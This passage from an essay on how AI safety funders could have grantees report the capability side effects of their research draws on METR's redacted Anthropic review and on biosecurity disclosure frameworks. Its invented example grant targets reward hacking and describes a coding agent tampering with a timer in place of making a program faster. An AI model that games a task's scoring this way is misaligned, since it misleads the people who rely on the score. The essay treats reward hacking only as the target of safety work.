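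Estimates of algorithmic progress are among the most useful information for an outsider asking how much a particular method contributed. Another gap matters even more for safety research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. METR's assessment therefore can't confirm the 6% share that Anthropic reported for safety work.

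Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment could not have happened otherwise. That view is reasonable because the arrangement was voluntary and Anthropic could have refused to let METR in. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also points out that most of what the public knows about such technology and its risks has come from the companies. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask to see the full report.

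Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted version in late November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) said that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private.

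Byrne's distinction is also right for a safety funder. Private disclosure carries some risk, because a confidential reader might leak, but much less than publication. White doesn't explain in the letter why that smaller risk is too great.

White's two reasons are also hard to tell apart from outside the company. Bostrom treats a company's fear of losing ground to a rival as a hazard distinct from any danger to the public. A redaction that keeps a training method from competitors may slow a dangerous race, and it certainly protects the company's lead. Byrne thinks Anthropic's reasoning adds to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence which motive mattered more. A reader with no stake in the company who had seen the redacted passages could at least judge whether they would help a rival.

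### Reasons to understate

Readers could at least see the redactions, but careful wording can leave out nearly as much without anyone noticing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just below twofold and thought the true overall figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

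Anthropic's private version also described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low, which gives some support to the public wording. But a small difference in wording matters when a company has attached a warning threshold to the result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

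A grantee would face the same temptation on a smaller scale. If a funder looks closely at any method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25 or more, a researcher who measures 1.24 will be tempted to report only that the gain is below the threshold. The funder should ask for the measured gain and its range, and have someone other than the researcher compare them with the threshold.

Researchers can also understate an effect by choosing among defensible numbers. METR's estimate from the capability index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR did the analysis. Without inventing any data, a company could have picked a figure near the bottom to seem cautious or one near the top to impress investors. Naming the tests and the method of analysis in advance removes much of this freedom, and someone who can rerun the analysis will find much of the selective reporting that remains.

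An outside reader can also catch ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, which had relied partly on a survey about how people used one of Anthropic's models. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Someone checking a grantee's report should likewise judge separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the grantee's evidence supports it.

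### Reasons not to look

A duty to report changes in training cost may discourage researchers from measuring it, because a researcher who never does can truthfully report that she knows of no change. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some AI companies from testing rigorously. They suggest safe harbours, rules that protect a company from legal liability arising from what it reports.

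A funder can deal with this partly by specifying the measurement and paying for it. It can also promise in writing that a reported capability gain will not by itself end or reduce a grant. The promise would bind only that funder. Another funder with stricter views might read the report and turn the researcher down, which is a further reason to limit who sees the report.

Reporting might also lead researchers to avoid useful projects. Suppose one project would cut a dangerous behaviour by 12 percentage points and make training cheaper, while another would cut it by 3 points and leave the cost of training unchanged. A researcher who expects trouble over any capability gain will choose the second. On Christiano's way of counting, that would usually be the worse choice. Hendrycks might reply that a little pressure to avoid capability gains is healthy. The funder can reduce this pressure by explaining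 how it weighs safety benefits against capability gains. It can check whether the pressure remains by asking grantees anonymously if they dropped or changed a project because of the report.

Finally, reporting creates paperwork. Kolt and colleagues warn that even AI developers may lack the resources to collect and document everything they are supposed to report, and a four-person nonprofit has far less time to spare. Funders of biology research have a sensible way to reduce the work in *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, whose drafting was led by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Funders who follow it first judge proposals on scientific merit and review the risks only of those on the shortlist. They screen these quickly, then ask for a detailed assessment of the few that seem dangerous.

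The saving can be large. Suppose 300 groups apply for money, a quick screen takes an hour and a detailed assessment takes ten. If every group did both, they would spend 3,300 hours. If only the 60 shortlisted groups did the screen, and six of them needed the detailed assessment, the total would be 120 hours.

Coefficient Giving helped pay for NTI's guidance, but the public instructions for its own 2025 AI safety funding call included no questions about capability effects.

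### Putting a report together

The design below combines measurements from AI research, a timetable from biology, and access rules from proposals for AI companies. It is not a published standard, and nobody has shown that it works as a whole.

The grantee would report at three points:

| When | What the grantee provides | Who looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| Application, if shortlisted | A prediction of any capability effect, the tests she will run, and how others might use the method | The funder's staff, in a quick screen |
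| Before the first public release | Results on safety, general capability and cost, and a list of what she did not test | An outside researcher, for a random sample and for any surprising case |
| One to two years after publication | Known users and products, and any new measurements | The funder's staff, who also contact the users |

At the application stage nobody knows the result, so the prediction is useful mainly for committing to tests in advance and spotting unusual projects. The report before publication is the most useful, because by then the researcher has her measurements and can still change what she releases. Only the last report can cover adoption, but it comes when the project has ended and the staff may have left. A funder could set aside a small final payment for it, perhaps $5,000 of a $500,000 grant.

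*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, uses similar timing for biological research. Researchers look for information hazards before, during and after a project. They rate the probability and the impact of harm on five-point scales, and together the ratings put the project in one of four groups, from no risk to critical risk. Most projects go ahead. For some, researchers must leave sensitive methods or data out of their publications, and in rare cases the institution may stop the work.

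Atanda and colleagues concede that this approach relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fall short, so they include an independent body in the reviews. A safety funder could copy the stages and the independent review. It should be more careful about copying the scales, because raters would first have to agree on how much harm a capability gain does. Christiano and Soares might read the same measurements and rate the gain's impact at opposite ends of the scale.

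NTI's guidance also advises funders to require a plan for pausing work and notifying them if a project produces an unexpected result with serious consequences. In AI, pausing publication would usually be enough. For example, a researcher who expected her method to have no effect on training costs but found that it halved them would tell the funder before posting the paper, and they could take a few weeks to decide what to release.

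The researcher who led the project should fill in the report, since she knows which comparisons she ran. The person checking it should have no financial interest in the result and should disclose anything close to one. For example, one member of METR's team for its Anthropic assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

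### Who should see which part

Kolt and colleagues propose that AI companies give different readers different information. Only government bodies would learn how a company builds its models, including its training methods and computing power. Government bodies, other developers and independent experts would all see information about risks and the measures that reduce them. A developer would receive other developers' information only if it contributed its own.

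Kolt and colleagues admit that the boundary is hard to draw, and they give a new alignment technique as an example of a difficult case. The technique helps to reduce risk, which is a reason to share it with other developers, but it may also be part of what makes a model capable, so there is a case for telling only the government. They don't offer a precise rule for such cases.

A funder can avoid some of the difficulty by splitting the report into public and restricted parts instead of trying to classify the technique. The public part could contain the safety result, the general scores and the list of what remains untested. Only the funder and the person checking the report would see the measured compute saving and the description of how others might exploit it. Grantees would stay free to publish their own measurements, as researchers do now. Many would not bother, so readers could infer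 little from one grantee's silence.

The funder could still publish totals, such as "three of 60 projects had a compute-equivalent gain above 1.1", which would help supply the estimates Christiano asked for. But it should not break the totals down too finely, because if it had funded only one project on a topic, a total for that topic would identify the grantee. Kolt and colleagues raise the same problem with anonymous reports from AI companies, since the tests a company ran may reveal who it is.

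A confidential store of such results would be a target for theft. Kolt and colleagues want a government body to have good information security, technical competence, the capacity to act on what it learns, and independence before it receives sensitive reports. Many foundations would struggle to meet the first two conditions. A foundation that can't keep the detailed measurements safe could leave them with the grantee, let the outside researcher inspect them there, and keep only a rough range such as "between 1.1 and 1.25".

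Every public version should include a notice like the one METR secured, stating what type of information is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. If the funder withholds compute measurements for all its projects, the notice will not single anyone out.

### An invented report

A nonprofit receives $500,000 to reduce reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in how a task is scored. For example, a coding agent asked to make a program run faster might tamper with the timer instead. The nonprofit trains an open model with reinforcement learning on thousands of practice tasks, using a new method that finds and removes the attempts that cheated so the model doesn't learn from them.

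In the application, the lead researcher predicts little effect on general capability and names five tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. She also promises to record how much compute each training run uses. Before posting the paper, she fills in the second report:

| Field | Her answer | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result | Reward hacking fell from 20% to 8% on 500 test tasks | Everyone |
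| General capability | Average score rose from 61.0 to 61.4, with noise of 0.5 | Everyone |
| Training cost | The same performance with 15% less compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.18 | Funder and checker |
| Cost of running the model | No change | Funder and checker |
| Who might use it | Companies that train coding agents, to save money or to make the agents easier to sell | Funder and checker |
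| Could they take the saving without the safety benefit? | Probably not, because the saving comes from removing the cheating | Funder and checker |
| Would others have found it? | Two other groups are working on similar methods, so perhaps within six months | Funder and checker |
| Not tested | Larger models and other stages of training | Everyone |

The model cheated on 100 of the 500 tasks before and on 40 afterwards, a difference far too large to be chance. The change in general capability is much less certain, because the rise of 0.4 points is smaller than the noise of 0.5. If the researcher had reported only test scores, she could have truthfully written that the method had no measurable effect on general capabilities.

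The training records, however, show that the method saves compute. She ran five pairs of training runs, with and without the method, and compared how much compute each run needed to reach the same level on the practice tasks. The method saved 15% on average, and between 12% and 18% in individual pairs. The average saving equals a compute-efficiency gain of about 1.18 times (1/0.85), and the gains in individual pairs range from 1.14 to 1.22.

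The two measurements are consistent. If doubling the training compute normally adds 1.7 points to the average score, using 1.18 times as much would add about 0.4 points, which is the rise she saw. The tests were too noisy to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. Reducing the noise to 0.2 points, half the size of the rise, would have taken about six times as much testing. But the same effect would be worth $15 million to a company that spends $100 million on this kind of training.

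The outside researcher reruns the five tests on saved copies of the models and checks the compute records. She agrees with the result but notes that the saving applies only to reinforcement learning, the stage the nonprofit ran. If a company uses half its training compute on that stage, the method would save 7.5% of the total, and the overall gain would be about 1.08.

The funder now has to decide whether anything should stay private. By published estimates of algorithmic progress, the whole field gains a factor of 1.18 in about three to nine weeks, so a long delay would achieve little. The saving also comes from the part of the method that prevents cheating, so a company that adopts the method to save money will get a model that cheats less, which is what advocates of a negative alignment tax hope for. The funder therefore encourages the group to advertise the saving. It might have decided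 differently if the 15% had come from a separate change to the training that a company could copy on its own.

Two years later the funder pays the researcher to write the final report. She contacts four companies that train coding agents. One uses the method and measures a saving of 5% in a much larger model, a gain of about 1.05 for that stage. Another tried it and found no saving, and the other two decline to answer. The funder adds the new figures beside the original 1.18 and lists the two companies that declined as unknown rather than as non-users.
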